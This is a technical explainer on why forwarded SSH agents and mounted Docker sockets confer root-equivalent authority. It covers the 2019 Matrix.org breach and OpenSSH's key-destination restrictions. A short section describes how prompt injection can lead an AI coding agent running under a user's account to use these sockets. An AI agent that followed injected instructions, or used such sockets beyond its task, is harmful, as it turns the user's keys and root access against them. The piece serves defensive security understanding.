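# Forwarded SSH agents and mounted container runtime sockets as root-equivalent authority

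## Sockets, daemons and the authority they lend

Unix-like operating systems such as Linux and macOS decide what a program may do mainly by the user account it runs under. Every file has an owner, a group and a set of permissions. When a process (a running program) tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks the process's account against those permissions and allows or refuses the attempt. The administrator account, root, passes nearly all of these checks.

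The checks cover only what a process does itself, not what it can get another program to do for it. Two programs common on developers' machines, ssh-agent and the Docker daemon, exist to act for other programs, and both take requests through a Unix socket. A process that can reach one of these sockets can often do far more than you would expect from its account. Programmers now run AI agents, language models that run commands and use tools, under the same accounts and on machines with these sockets.

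### Unix sockets and daemons

A Unix socket is an address through which programs on one machine exchange messages. Like a file, it has a path, an owner and permissions, but it stores no data. A process that connects to it gets a two-way channel to the program listening there. That program is usually a daemon, a background program that carries out requests with its own rights rather than the requester's.

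The permissions on the socket determine who may connect. Rory McCune's *An Introduction to Docker Security* explains that the Docker socket by default belongs to the user root and the group docker, with mode 660, so only root and members of that group can connect. The kernel checks these permissions only at the moment of connection. After that it just carries bytes, and does not distinguish a request to list containers from one that would destroy the machine. Any finer control has to come from the daemon, and the Docker daemon has none by default. McCune writes that any user with access to the socket can run every command, and that few people have adopted the plugins that can approve or refuse individual requests.

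### What ssh-agent does

SSH (Secure Shell) is the standard protocol for logging in to remote machines. Many users log in with a key pair, keeping the private key themselves and storing the public key on the server. At login, the two machines first agree on a session identifier. The user's SSH program then creates a login request that names the account and the public key, and uses the private key to sign the request together with the session identifier. The server checks the signature against the public key. Because the signature covers the session identifier, it can't be reused for another login.

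Private keys are usually stored on disk, protected by a passphrase. ssh-agent holds the unlocked keys in memory and makes signatures on request, so the user doesn't have to type the passphrase at every login. *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* (Miller, 2026), the internet standard for communicating with such programs, defines requests to add or remove keys, list the public keys, lock the store with a passphrase, and sign a piece of data. No request returns a private key. OpenBSD, the project behind OpenSSH, also guarantees in its manual that ssh-agent performs private key operations itself and returns only the result.

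Nobody can copy a key out through the socket, but an intruder has little need to, because a login takes a signature and ssh-agent by default signs for any process that can connect. Agent forwarding, an SSH option that lets programs on a remote machine send requests to the user's local ssh-agent, extends this access to the remote machine. *SSH agent restriction* (Damien Miller, 2022) describes the usual attack, in which a user forwards an ssh-agent to a machine controlled by an attacker, who then has full use of the keys and logs in somewhere else with them.

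On the local machine, the main protection is the socket's permissions, which let only the current user open it. OpenBSD's current manual page, *SSH-AGENT(1)*, warns that the socket is still "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user". Every program the user starts counts as such an instance. By default, a loaded key stays in the agent until someone removes it or ssh-agent exits.

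### What the Docker daemon does

A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives a separate view of the machine, with its own files, process list and network connection. The machine that runs the containers is the host, and all its ordinary containers share its kernel. Docker, whose software builds and runs containers, says in its security documentation that processes in one container cannot see those in another or in the host, and that even root inside a container normally lacks many of root's usual powers, such as loading new code into the kernel.

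The docker command that a programmer types sends a request to the Docker daemon, which normally runs as root and creates the container. The request can include exceptions to the container's isolation. The most important exception here is the bind mount, which makes a host file or directory visible inside the container. Programmers often use bind mounts to give a container the source code they are working on. But the requester chooses the directory, and Docker points out that it can be the top of the host's file system, which the container can then alter without restriction. Docker concludes in its documentation that "only trusted users should be allowed to control your Docker daemon".

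Early versions of Docker accepted requests on a local network port. A malicious web page could make a browser on the same machine send requests to that port, so from version 0.5.2 Docker used a Unix socket, where ordinary file permissions could restrict access. This works as long as the socket stays out of containers. Bind mounts can share sockets as well as directories, and if the host's Docker socket is mounted in a container, processes there can send requests to the host's daemon. The daemon runs outside the container's isolation, so the isolation does not limit what the daemon does for them.

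### AI agents, sandboxes and prompt injection

A coding AI agent reads and edits a project's files, runs the tests and reacts to the results. Its commands run as ordinary processes under the user's account. Unless their access is restricted, they can open the user's ssh-agent socket, and the Docker socket too if the user belongs to the docker group.

A sandbox limits the files, network addresses and other programs that a process can reach. Containers can serve as sandboxes, as can microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernels. A sandbox that works by listing permitted directories may expose a socket that happens to be in one of them. ssh-agent long kept its sockets in /tmp, the shared directory for temporary files, which many sandboxes leave open because so much software needs it. OpenSSH 10.1 (2025) moved the sockets to a directory under the user's home, so that processes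 with restricted file access that includes /tmp could no longer use the agent's keys by accident. The change helps only if the sandbox blocks access to the home directory.

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that a language model will read while working, such as a web page, a bug report or a code comment, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This works because the model receives both the user's request and the attacker's text as text, and has no reliable way to separate instructions from material to work on. An attacker who succeeds needs no account on the machine because the AI agent already has one.

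### Permission and authority

Computer scientists distinguish a program's permission from its authority. In *Robust Composition*, a doctoral dissertation from 2006, Mark Miller (2011) defines permission as what a program may do to the things it can access directly, and authority as all the effects it can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. (He is not the Miller who develops OpenSSH.) In his example, Alice may write to /etc/passwd, the file that lists a Unix machine's accounts. Bob may not, but he may talk to Alice, and she writes any text he gives her to the file. Bob therefore has the authority to write to the file without having permission, and that authority depends on Alice's behaviour as well as on the permissions.

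The same thing happens with a socket. Suppose a process runs under an ordinary account that may write only to the directory /srv/work. On the same machine, a daemon runs as root and listens on a Unix socket that this account may open. The daemon accepts messages containing a path and some text, and writes the text to the path. If the process tries to change /etc/passwd itself, the kernel refuses. If it sends the daemon the same path and text, the kernel checks whether the account may connect to the socket and whether root may write to /etc/passwd. Both checks correctly pass and the file changes, but nothing has checked whether the process that sent the message may write to that file.

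So the process has permission to write to only one directory, but it has the authority to write anywhere. Because root's programs and settings are files, it can use that authority to run commands as root. If the daemon instead refused every path outside /srv/work/logs, the process would lose nearly all of its extra authority, even though the socket's permissions would be unchanged and the daemon would still run as root. An audit of file permissions would return the same report for both versions.

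Mark Miller turns this into a general warning about audits. Current permissions are trivial to list, but a decision based on them is unsafe, because the list leaves out indirect access. The quantity that matters is eventual authority (EA), everything the process will in fact be able to cause, and computing that exactly is intractable because it depends on how programs behave. An analyst has to settle for an upper bound. One bound (TA) looks only at which programs can reach which others, and assumes the worst of all of them. A tighter bound (BA) also takes into account the known behaviour of some of them:

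EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

If either bound excludes a forbidden effect, eventual authority excludes it too. However, the cruder bound would rule out many harmless arrangements, and it is the same for both versions of the file-writing daemon. The two bounds are close for the Docker daemon, which by default does whatever its interface allows for anyone who connects. ssh-agent refuses some requests. According to OpenBSD, it blocks requests to a FIDO key (a kind of hardware security token) by default if they might be website logins, so that lending the key for SSH does not also lend the user's web accounts. Mark Miller's definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms and of the bounds.

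The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, requires that each program have only the rights it needs. Mark Miller notes that "privilege" could mean permission or authority, and that the difference is enormous. A process with an ordinary account and an open Docker socket can satisfy the principle if privilege means permission, but violate it badly if privilege means authority.

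Ordinary desktop programs also run with more authority than they need. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro (2003) give the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs only a window, some mouse clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game, but can do everything its user can, including read the user's email. They argue that this is partly because programs receive file names and look up the files themselves. A copying program that receives two file names must be able to open any file the user might name. If the user's command shell opened the two files and passed them to the program already open, the program would need no other authority.

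### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it a licence to write files there so that it could record statistics. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had a licence to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

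Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence. The compiler could not specify to the system which one to use for a given file. Hardy finds the obvious repairs inadequate. Barring the system directory would block people with legitimate business in it, and barring the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy proposes using capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise its use. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

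The term "confused deputy" fits the two sockets only loosely. When the Docker daemon mounts the host's file system for whoever sent the request, it acts only on its own authority and the request is a proper use of its interface, so there is no confusion. Confusion can arise when another program stands between the daemon and an outsider. Docker gives the example of a web server that creates containers for its visitors. If the server does not check its parameters carefully, a visitor can pass values that make Docker create containers of the visitor's choosing.

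An AI agent under prompt injection is in the web server's position, but its input is harder to check because it has to judge free text rather than a few parameters. It also closely resembles Hardy's compiler, since it acts with its user's authority on words that may come from someone else. Semgrep's blog post *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI systems acting on the web will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates", though this is a security vendor's forecast, not a measurement.

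### What "root-equivalent" means

Access to a socket is root-equivalent if it is enough to gain the administrator account's powers on a specified machine. The machine must be specified because the two sockets give access to different machines.

Access to the socket of a Docker daemon running as root gives root on the machine where the daemon runs, which is often the user's own computer. If the daemon runs inside a virtual machine, the socket gives root inside that virtual machine, and the danger to the host depends on what the two share. Docker also has a rootless mode, which McCune describes as a way to limit the damage from an exposed socket. In this mode the daemon runs under an ordinary account, and the socket gives that account's powers. On a programmer's laptop, these can still include access to source code, saved passwords and SSH keys on disk.

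Access to an ssh-agent lets someone log in to any account that accepts one of its keys. This is root-equivalent on a given machine only if one of the keys opens the root account there, or an account that can become root, for example by running administrative commands without a password. On the user's own machine, it may add nothing. The full extent of the access is hard to know because ssh-agent can list its keys, but the record of which accounts accept them is on the remote machines. An old key may still open servers that its owner has forgotten.

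Some uses of SSH keys don't involve a root account. Programmers use the keys to send code to hosting services, and Damien Miller notes that people increasingly sign their code changes with them too. A process with access to the ssh-agent may be able to do both in the user's name, which could matter more for widely used software than root on one server.

The user can cut off this access quickly by deleting the agent's keys. The Miller standard recommends that an ssh-agent carry out a request to delete all its keys whatever its other policies, so that this works in an emergency. Deletion stops new signatures, but it does not end a login that has already succeeded or undo changes a process made while logged in.

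## The Matrix.org breach of 2019

In the spring of 2019, an intruder gained root access to most of the machines behind Matrix.org by using two developers' ssh-agents. Matrix is an open standard for decentralised messaging, and the project behind it also runs its oldest and largest server. Several of the project's developers had turned on agent forwarding for all of its machines so they could move between them without extra logins. They thought this was safe because the machines were their own.

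### The path of a forwarded request

Suppose a developer logs in from a laptop to a build server with agent forwarding turned on, and wants to continue from there to a database server. After the first login, the SSH server program on the build server creates a Unix socket there, owned by the account the developer logged in to. It also sets an environment variable, which programs inherit when they start, so that the developer's programs can find the socket. The socket connects through the encrypted SSH connection to the ssh-agent, which runs on the laptop and not on the build server.

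The login to the database server then goes like this:

1. The developer runs ssh on the build server. It opens the socket and requests a list of the available public keys.
2. The SSH server program passes the request along the connection without interpreting it. The ssh program on the laptop hands it to the local ssh-agent, and the list comes back the same way.
3. On the build server, ssh contacts the database server, agrees a session identifier with it and offers one of the keys.
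4. If the database server accepts that key for the account, ssh composes the login request and sends it through the socket for signing.
5. ssh-agent signs the request on the laptop. The signature travels back to the build server, and ssh presents it to the database server.

The database server receives a login with a valid signature from the build server and has no contact with the laptop. The private keys stay on the laptop, as OpenBSD points out, but any program on the build server that can open the socket can start the same exchange. Damien Miller notes that until 2022 the protocol could not distinguish a forwarded ssh-agent from a local one.

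On the build server, as on the laptop, the socket's file permissions let in that machine's root and every process under the same account. OpenBSD's *ssh* manual page warns that anyone who can bypass file permissions on the server can use the ssh-agent on the laptop. OpenSSH 10.1 moved forwarded sockets out of /tmp along with local ones, but root and unrestricted processes under the same account can still use them.

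Access through the socket ends when the developer disconnects, but a login takes very little time, and a program can wait weeks for the developer to connect. Once a login succeeds, it is a separate connection between the two servers and no longer depends on the laptop. If the intruder can edit the account's list of accepted keys, they can add their own key and no longer need the developer's ssh-agent.

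### From one build machine to 19 hosts

Matrix.org ran on about 30 hosts. The team had set up most of them in August 2017, when it had to leave its previous data centre at short notice and had no dedicated administrators. Developers installed standard Debian Linux and kept its default SSH settings, which allowed root logins and forwarding. They logged in to the servers over the open internet instead of setting up a private network for administration. In March 2018 the project hired a full-time specialist, but it assigned the new operations team to other systems, intending to move Matrix.org there eventually.

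One of the hosts ran Jenkins, a program that automatically builds and tests software. The team had put it on the public internet so that outside contributors could see the test results. The team then missed a security advisory for Jenkins, partly because most of its testing had moved to other services. On 13 March 2019 the intruder used the flaw described in the advisory to run commands on the server.

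From there the intruder reached a build machine, an old Mac Pro that tested the project's phone apps and accepted SSH logins from the internet. The intruder added a key to it and left a program that waited for someone to log in to the jenkins account with a forwarded ssh-agent. The program would then use the agent's keys to log in as root on as many other hosts as possible and add the intruder's public key to each.

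On 4 April at 12:32 GMT, 22 days after the intruder set the trap, a member of the team logged in to the build machine for administrative work, with SSH agent forwarding on because it was convenient for reaching other machines. That login gave the intruder root on most of the hosts where the team later found the intruder's key. On 5 April the intruder took two more hosts by hijacking another developer's ssh-agent as the developer logged in to a production server.

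The intruder spent most of the next two days looking for credentials and found many. The project kept its configuration, including unencrypted passwords and other secrets, in a private repository, and most accounts on most servers had a copy. The intruder also took the team's encrypted password database and installed back doors.

The team didn't notice the breach until a security researcher told them on 9 April that their Jenkins was out of date. While updating it the next day, they found an SSH key they didn't recognise in the root account. It was in a second, older key file that few people check, although the SSH server reads it by default, according to OpenBSD's *sshd_config* manual. The same key was in the same place on 19 hosts, possibly including the two taken on 5 April.

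The team locked the intruder out early on 11 April and rebuilt everything on new machines. It logged out every Matrix.org user, and those without a backup of their encryption keys lost access to their encrypted message history. It also had to replace the keys that sign the project's software packages, since some had been on compromised hosts. Google offered no way to replace the signing key of an Android app, so the project had to republish its app as a new one, without its ratings, reviews or download count. The team found no sign that anyone had altered the packages or the source code.

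On 12 April, a few hours after the main server came back, the intruder redirected the matrix.org address to a GitHub page that displayed some of the stolen data. None of the new machines had been compromised. The intruder needed only a key to the project's account at Cloudflare, the company that managed its domain name records. A team member had tried to replace this key by opening the shared administrator account on Cloudflare's website and pressing the button to change it, but the button changed that member's personal key, so the old key still worked. SecurityWeek's *Attacker Offers Advice to Matrix.org After Hacking Its Systems* mistakenly attributes this to neglect. Unlike a key in ssh-agent, the Cloudflare key could be copied and used from anywhere, long after the intruder had lost root.

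The intruder also posted advice on GitHub about the weaknesses they had used, but only after the team had removed their access. Given that timing, the back doors they had installed and the credentials they had copied, SecurityWeek was generous to conclude that they did not seem to have had malicious intentions.

### Which causes let it spread

Four main faults contributed to the damage to different degrees: an outdated Jenkins, a build machine open to the internet, SSH agent forwarding turned on for every matrix.org host, and developers' keys that gave access to root accounts.

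Updating Jenkins in time would have prevented this intrusion, but it would have closed only one way in. The team noted that an attacker with a previously unknown flaw could still have entered, and any other weakness on a host where developers forwarded their keys could have led to the same result. On 5 April, for example, the intruder hijacked a second developer's ssh-agent on a production server whose only connection to Jenkins was that the intruder had presumably reached it through the first hijack.

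Closing the build machine's SSH port would probably have achieved even less. The port let the intruder return easily, but the flaw in Jenkins had already given them a way onto the machine. The waiting program needed a developer to log in, which developers would still have had to do somehow.

Without forwarding, the program would have found no socket and obtained no signatures. *The Problem with SSH Agent Forwarding*, a blog post from the day of the defacement, quotes one of the intruder's GitHub messages as claiming that "complete compromise could have been avoided" if developers had been barred from using forwarding. The intruder might still have reached more than two machines, because most servers had copies of the configuration repository and the secrets in it might have opened other routes. Those routes would have been slower and less certain than logging in as root everywhere at once.

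The damage was so great because the developers' keys opened root accounts. If they had opened only ordinary accounts, the program could still have logged in to those and read the repository if a copy was there. But it would have needed another weakness on each host to become root, or to add keys and back doors for other users. And if each key had worked on only a few hosts, a hijack would have spread only to those. So removing forwarding would have stopped the spread that took place, while limiting the keys would have slowed it and reduced the access each hijack gave.

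The company behind the project also ran a commercial hosting service on newer machines, almost entirely separate from the old ones, with root login disabled and settings managed by software. The team found no evidence that the intruder had compromised any of the newer machines. This is only a rough comparison, because nobody knows how hard the intruder tried, and part of the service's administration still ran on the old machines. But the team clearly knew how to configure SSH safely in 2019 and had done so elsewhere, though it had never got around to fixing the older hosts, which it had meant to be temporary.

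### The advice to forward only to trusted hosts

OpenSSH does not forward the agent by default. According to the Linux manual page *ssh_config(5)*, users have to enable forwarding in their own SSH client settings, either for one host or for a pattern of hostnames. The usual advice was to enable it only for trusted hosts. GitHub's guide, for instance, warned users against enabling it for every server and told them to list only servers they trusted and intended to use with forwarding. Several Matrix.org administrators therefore enabled it for every hostname ending in matrix.org, reasoning that if they couldn't trust their own servers, they couldn't trust any.

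They arguably followed only half of the advice, because a pattern for the whole domain includes machines on which nobody needs forwarding. A shorter list might have left out the build machine, but it might well have included it, because the developer who logged in on 4 April wanted to reach other hosts from there. The production server of 5 April would have been an even more natural choice for the list.

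A more serious problem with the advice is that users can't see what they need to judge. They can easily find out who owns a server, but forwarding is safe only if nobody else has root on it or can run programs under the same account when they log in. If an intruder stays quiet, a compromised server looks the same as a trusted one. Between 13 March and 9 April, the Matrix.org team had every ordinary reason to trust its build machine, but the machine was compromised.

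A stricter rule would be to forward an agent only to machines protected at least as well as every machine its keys can open. The build machine would have failed this test, since it took its work from a program on the public internet and the developers' keys opened the production hosts. But the rule would also exclude much of what people want forwarding for. Many organisations have everyone log in through one machine at the edge of their network, which is by design more exposed than the machines behind it.

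Engineers had known about the risk for years. In *Agent forwarding*, a message to an internet standards mailing list, Tatu (2013) quotes Simon Josefsson's warning that a compromised remote system can use a visitor's credentials to log in elsewhere, normally without the visitor noticing. The message also includes a reply that this is hard to fix without losing logins without prompts, which are the reason people use ssh-agent. Two years later, *SSH Agent Forwarding considered harmful* (2015) told readers not to use forwarding at all. The breach added a well-documented case in which competent people followed the milder advice and it failed.

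### ProxyJump and the other replacements

The Matrix.org team concluded that, in general, nobody should ever use agent forwarding. The team had been using it for several jobs and needed another way to do each one.

The most common job was reaching one machine through another, and for this the team adopted ProxyJump, an option in OpenSSH since version 7.3. The ssh program on the laptop logs in to the intermediate machine, called the jump host, and has it open an ordinary network connection to the target. It then carries out a second, complete SSH login through that connection. The laptop and the target establish the session identifier between themselves and encrypt everything that follows, so the jump host relays data it can't read. The ssh program gets its signature from the ssh-agent on the laptop, so no agent socket appears on the jump host and an intruder with root there can't send requests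 to the agent.

That intruder might still try to impersonate the target. But each server has its own key, and ssh warns the user if the key differs from the one it recorded earlier. On a first connection ssh has no recorded key to compare, so the user has to check the key some other way. Oracle's *Using ProxyJump For Access Through a Jump Host* recommends ProxyJump over agent forwarding and says it needs no configuration on the server. The jump host must be able to relay network connections, which OpenSSH servers allow by default.

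ProxyJump would have prevented the program on the build machine from using the developer's ssh-agent. The developer could have done the administrative work there and connected to the other hosts from the laptop, through the build machine if necessary, without forwarding the agent.

It does not help when the program that has to log in runs on the remote machine itself, for example when a server copies files straight to another server or fetches private source code from GitHub. For regular jobs like these, the team recommended a deploy key, an SSH key that is stored on the server, created for one purpose and allowed only a few actions. This is worse than forwarding in one respect, because an intruder with root can copy the key and use it later from elsewhere. However, the intruder can perform only those few actions with it, whereas the Matrix.org intruder gained root on more than half of the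 project's hosts through a hijacked ssh-agent. A server needs no key for public source code, which it can download over HTTPS.

The team also disabled forwarding on the new servers. This prevents accidents, such as when a developer's settings still contain the old pattern, but it isn't a strong barrier. The 2019 edition of OpenBSD's server manual says that disabling forwarding does not improve security unless users also lack shell access (the ability to run commands), because they can install their own forwarding programs. An intruder with root on the server can also turn forwarding back on and wait for a visitor whose ssh program still offers it. Turning forwarding off on the laptop avoids this.

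Even administrators who tried to disable agent forwarding on their servers may not have succeeded. OpenSSH *release 10.0* (2025) fixed a fault in DisableForwarding, a server option that should have turned off all kinds of forwarding but had failed to block agent forwarding. Users who had kept the default on their own machines, which leaves agent forwarding off, were not exposed.

Some of the team's other changes limit what a hijack can achieve. Root can no longer log in over SSH, and developers have separate keys for each device and for privileged and ordinary work. Logins require a second factor, so a signature from a hijacked ssh-agent is not enough. The website deploys automatically, which removes one reason for developers to log in to production servers. The team also manages the lists of accepted keys centrally, and users can no longer edit their own. That rule alone would not have stopped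 an intruder who already had root, but the team believed that monitoring the SSH settings would have exposed the planted keys at once instead of after six days.

The project urged those who package OpenSSH to ship safer defaults. In May 2019 Antoine Beaupré followed this up by asking Debian to disable forwarding on servers by default. Watson (2019), replying for Debian in *Bug#929684*, wrote that he would rather not depart further from OpenSSH's own settings. He said that if the change was a good idea, it should be made as far upstream as possible, by OpenSSH's developers, and that he could find no such request in their bug tracker.

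OpenSSH developer Damien Miller agrees that users should generally avoid forwarding and prefer ProxyJump, but he does not say "never" and calls forwarded ssh-agents useful. In the reader comments collected in *Restricting SSH agent keys* (2022), he adds that ProxyJump is sometimes impossible or inconvenient, and another reader gives the example of working on a remote server with source code that is only available over SSH. A deploy key can cover much of this, but it fits less well when several people share the server and each needs to act under their own name, because each would have to leave a key where root can copy it.

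For people who can't avoid forwarding, *Safer SSH agent forwarding* suggests starting a separate ssh-agent for the session, loading only the key for the machine they want to reach, and having the agent ask for confirmation before each signature. This keeps the user's other keys out of an intruder's reach. A separate ssh-agent would have done little good on its own at Matrix.org, because a single developer's key gave access to so many root accounts. Matrix.org would also have needed either keys that each gave access to fewer accounts or an ssh-agent that could refuse to sign for the wrong destination, which OpenSSH did not offer until 2022.

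## OpenSSH's limits on where a forwarded key can be used

Until 2022, forwarding an ssh-agent usually let the remote host use every key in it, for every account those keys could open. OpenSSH 8.9, announced on 23 February 2022, added a system for restricting where ssh-agent may use a key (Openwall, 2022). If a user loads a key for two servers only, an intruder who takes over the forwarded socket can use that key to log in to those two servers and no others. OpenSSH's developers had to change the SSH login process to make this work, because ssh-agent had never received the information it needed to refuse a request.

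### What ssh-agent could not see

A signing request contains a public key, the data to sign and flags for the signature format. Damien Miller's protocol standard has no field in the request for the server that will receive the signature or the machine that asked for it.

A login request names the account, so ssh-agent could have seen that someone wanted to log in as root, but not on which server. The session identifier depends on the server's identity, but it is a hash, a short value from which nobody can recover the inputs. ssh-agent takes no part in the exchange that produces the identifier, so it had nothing to compare it with.

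The agent also could not detect the route, since a forwarded request looked the same as a local one. It lacked the information to enforce a rule such as "sign only for the database server".

ssh-agent didn't insist on login requests either. Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures*, describe the protocol as a "signing oracle for arbitrary messages", which means that whoever reaches the socket can get a signature on whatever they like. They tested 24 SSH programs and found two, AbsoluteTelnet and Tectia SSH, that forward the ssh-agent by default, so every server their users visit can ask for signatures unless the user has turned the setting off. Miller's standard now tells developers not to do this. AbsoluteTelnet's developers told the researchers that they intend to change the default.

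### Expiry, confirmation and touch

Users have some older controls. When they load a key, they can set a lifetime in seconds, after which ssh-agent deletes the key. They can also have ssh-agent ask for confirmation before each use. If the key is on a FIDO security key, the device can require a touch for each signature.

Expiry shortens the time in which an intruder can use the key, which helps when someone leaves a session open overnight. It helps much less against a program that waits for a login, like the one at Matrix.org, because the key has to be loaded when the user needs it. A ten-minute lifetime would have given that program plenty of time.

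Damien Miller calls confirmation "somewhat easy to phish", although it looks stronger. Suppose a developer on a compromised build server starts a login to the database server. The intruder's program detects this and quickly sends its own request, for a login to the mail server. A window appears on the developer's laptop asking whether to allow the use of the key. The developer was expecting a window then, and this one shows neither the destination nor the route, so the developer clicks "yes". A second window then appears for the real login, and the developer can easily mistake it for a glitch.

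A touch has the same weakness, because it shows that somebody is at the laptop but not that they know what they are approving. In the comments on *Restricting SSH agent keys*, Miller describes an attacker who waits until the user does something that needs a touch and gets another request in ahead of it.

Still, each approval gives the intruder only one signature. The program at Matrix.org was meant to get root on more than a dozen hosts. Confirmation would probably have slowed that attack and shown the developer a dozen unexplained prompts, which might well have alarmed them. But Miller says people seldom use either expiry or confirmation. Confirmation also works poorly with AI agents, because a user whose AI agent makes dozens of connections in an afternoon has to approve each one without knowing where it goes, and will soon be tempted to turn the prompts off.

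### How ssh-agent learned the destination

Miller explains the new system with a user who loads one key and permits three uses of it:

- from the user's own machine to the server scylla, under any account
- from the user's own machine to the server cetus, as perseus
- through scylla to the server charybdis, as medea

When the user loads the key with ssh-add, the program looks up each server's host key, which is the server's own key and is normally recorded by ssh on the first connection. ssh-add sends the host keys and the user's list to ssh-agent, which stores both with the user's key.

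ssh-agent then has to find out where each request comes from and where it leads. For this, OpenSSH added a message called session binding, which ssh sends whenever it opens a connection to ssh-agent. The message contains the server's host key, the session identifier and the server's signature over that identifier. A flag marks whether the connection is for a login or for forwarding. The server already makes this signature at the start of every SSH connection, so it doesn't have to do anything new. ssh-agent checks the signature and adds the server to a list that it keeps for as long as the connection lasts. According to OpenSSH's *PROTOCOL.agent*, it refuses a session identifier it has already recorded, and it accepts no further bindings once a connection is bound for a login.

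The login request also has a new version, in which the data that ssh-agent signs includes the host key of the server that will receive it.

Suppose the user has logged in to scylla with forwarding on and now wants to continue to charybdis as medea:

1. On scylla, ssh contacts charybdis and agrees a session identifier with it. Charybdis signs the identifier with its host key.
2. ssh opens the forwarded socket on scylla. On the laptop, ssh opens a new connection to ssh-agent and binds it to the session with scylla, marked as forwarding, before it passes anything on.
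3. ssh on scylla sends its own binding for the session with charybdis, marked as a login. ssh-agent now has a route of two servers, scylla and then charybdis.
4. ssh on scylla composes the login request for medea, with charybdis's host key in it, and sends it for signing.
5. ssh-agent reads the session identifier, the account and the host key out of the data. It compares them with the bindings, and compares the whole route with the user's list. Everything matches, so it signs.

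If the user tried to log in from scylla to cetus, ssh-agent would refuse, because the list allows cetus only from the laptop. It would also refuse a login to charybdis as root.

An intruder with root on scylla might connect to cetus but send a binding that names charybdis. That binding needs charybdis's signature over the session identifier of the connection to cetus, and charybdis signs only the identifiers of its own connections. An intruder who had stolen charybdis's host key could forge the signature, and an early version of the design, which left the login request unchanged, was open to this attack. In the final version, ssh-agent signs a login request that contains charybdis's host key, and cetus rejects it because the key is not its own. Servers needed new software to make this check.

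A reader of the OpenSSH mailing list proposed a way around the limits. The user forwards the ssh-agent to cetus, where an attacker has root. The attacker logs in from cetus to scylla with a password, then uses the forwarded ssh-agent to continue to charybdis, since the key's list of permitted hops allows charybdis through scylla. Miller (2022), in *Please help test recent changes*, replied that this should fail because the laptop has already bound the agent connection to cetus, and the key's list permits no hop from there.

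Miller had also considered a simpler design, in which ssh-agent would offer several sockets, each giving access to different keys. It would have needed a lot of manual configuration and given no cryptographic guarantee of where the keys could be used.

### A network of 30 hosts

A hypothetical company has 30 hosts, about as many as Matrix.org had. One developer's key can be used to log in to an administrator account on every host. Each day the developer logs in to the build server with forwarding on, and from there to the database server. An intruder with root on the build server is waiting for the developer's next login.

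| How the developer loads the key | Other hosts the intruder can log in to with it |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | 29 |
| Laptop to build server; through build server to database server | 1 |
| Laptop to build server; laptop to database server | 0 |

With the second arrangement, the intruder can get into the database server and may control it completely. They can't use the key to go further, because the list includes no hop from the database server to another host.

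The third arrangement permits the same two hosts, but only from the laptop. The key doesn't appear in the list of available keys on the build server. The developer can still reach the database server through the build server by using ProxyJump, since ssh-agent treats that connection as local. This arrangement is the better choice unless the program that logs in has to run on the build server itself.

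The numbers include only logins with this key. The database server may hold passwords or other keys that give access to more hosts, as many of Matrix.org's servers did.

They also assume that the developer restricts every key in the ssh-agent. The developer presumably needs access to the other 28 hosts, and might load a second, unrestricted key for them. If that key goes into the same ssh-agent, the intruder can use it instead of the restricted one, and the number goes back up to 29. Keeping the unrestricted key in a separate ssh-agent that the developer never forwards would avoid this.

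Even a single key can lose its restrictions if it is loaded again. Under Miller's standard, the agent should replace the key's old limits with those in the new request, if any. OpenSSH has a setting that automatically loads keys into ssh-agent when the user first needs them. A developer who has turned it on and types the passphrase to reach a host that isn't on the list could unknowingly replace the restricted copy with an unrestricted one. An intruder on the build server can't do this, because ssh-agent accepts changes to a restricted key only from its own machine.

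### What a restricted key still allows

The restrictions don't help ssh-agent recognise a compromised host. If the user allows the key to be used through scylla to reach charybdis, an intruder who takes over scylla can log in to charybdis as medea. Miller suggests thinking of each permission as lending the key to a host, and trusting it only slightly more than that host.

The intruder doesn't have to work from scylla either. They can relay the connection to their own machine, running software that sends no bindings, and log in to charybdis from there. They can also replay old binding messages to make the route look longer than it is, because ssh-agent can't check whether a binding is fresh. Neither method lets them use the key to log in to a destination the user hasn't permitted. ssh-agent can rely on the destination, and usually on the first server in the route, which the laptop's own ssh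 reports, but not on the servers in between. So a company can't use key restrictions to force all its administrators through one monitored machine.

The list also cannot restrict which account on scylla may use the key. Miller considered including this restriction but left it out because ssh-agent has no trustworthy source for the account name.

The restrictions also apply to local processes. An AI agent that can open the ssh-agent socket on the laptop can use Miller's example key to reach only scylla, cetus and, through scylla, charybdis. For someone who runs an AI agent under their own account, this may be more useful than the protection against remote servers.

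However, the list names only hosts and accounts, so it can't limit what anyone does after logging in. Someone using a key for a code hosting service can still change every project that the account can change. *CapSeal* (2026), a design for giving AI agents limited use of secrets, therefore gives them no access to an ssh-agent. Instead, a separate program makes the SSH connection for the AI agent. It checks the server's host key against a stored copy and runs only commands that fit an approved template. *CapSeal* argues that limits on forwarding are hard to enforce and provide weaker isolation than this design. The approach controls more, but someone has to write the templates, and one careless template could allow nearly anything.

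Old software can also stop a restricted key from working. A login directly from the laptop works with any server, but to go beyond the first server, the ssh program on the intermediate machine must send bindings and the destination must accept the new login request. If either is too old, ssh-agent refuses to sign. Many organisations still run such versions. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-73281*, an advisory about a later flaw, notes that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6, 7 and 8, and version 9 up to 9.6, ship OpenSSH releases from before 8.9. Refusing is safe, but ssh-agent records the reason only in debugging logs that are off by default, so a user who sees an unexplained failure may well load the key without restrictions.

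The user's machine must also have the servers' host keys in advance. ssh-add accepts a pattern such as "all production servers", but converts it into a list of the matching host keys stored on the machine at that moment. If a server is added later or rebuilt with a new host key, it won't be on the list, and the user has to load their own key into the agent again. Miller recommends that organisations use host certificates. One central key signs the certificates for all the servers, so the user's machine needs only that key.

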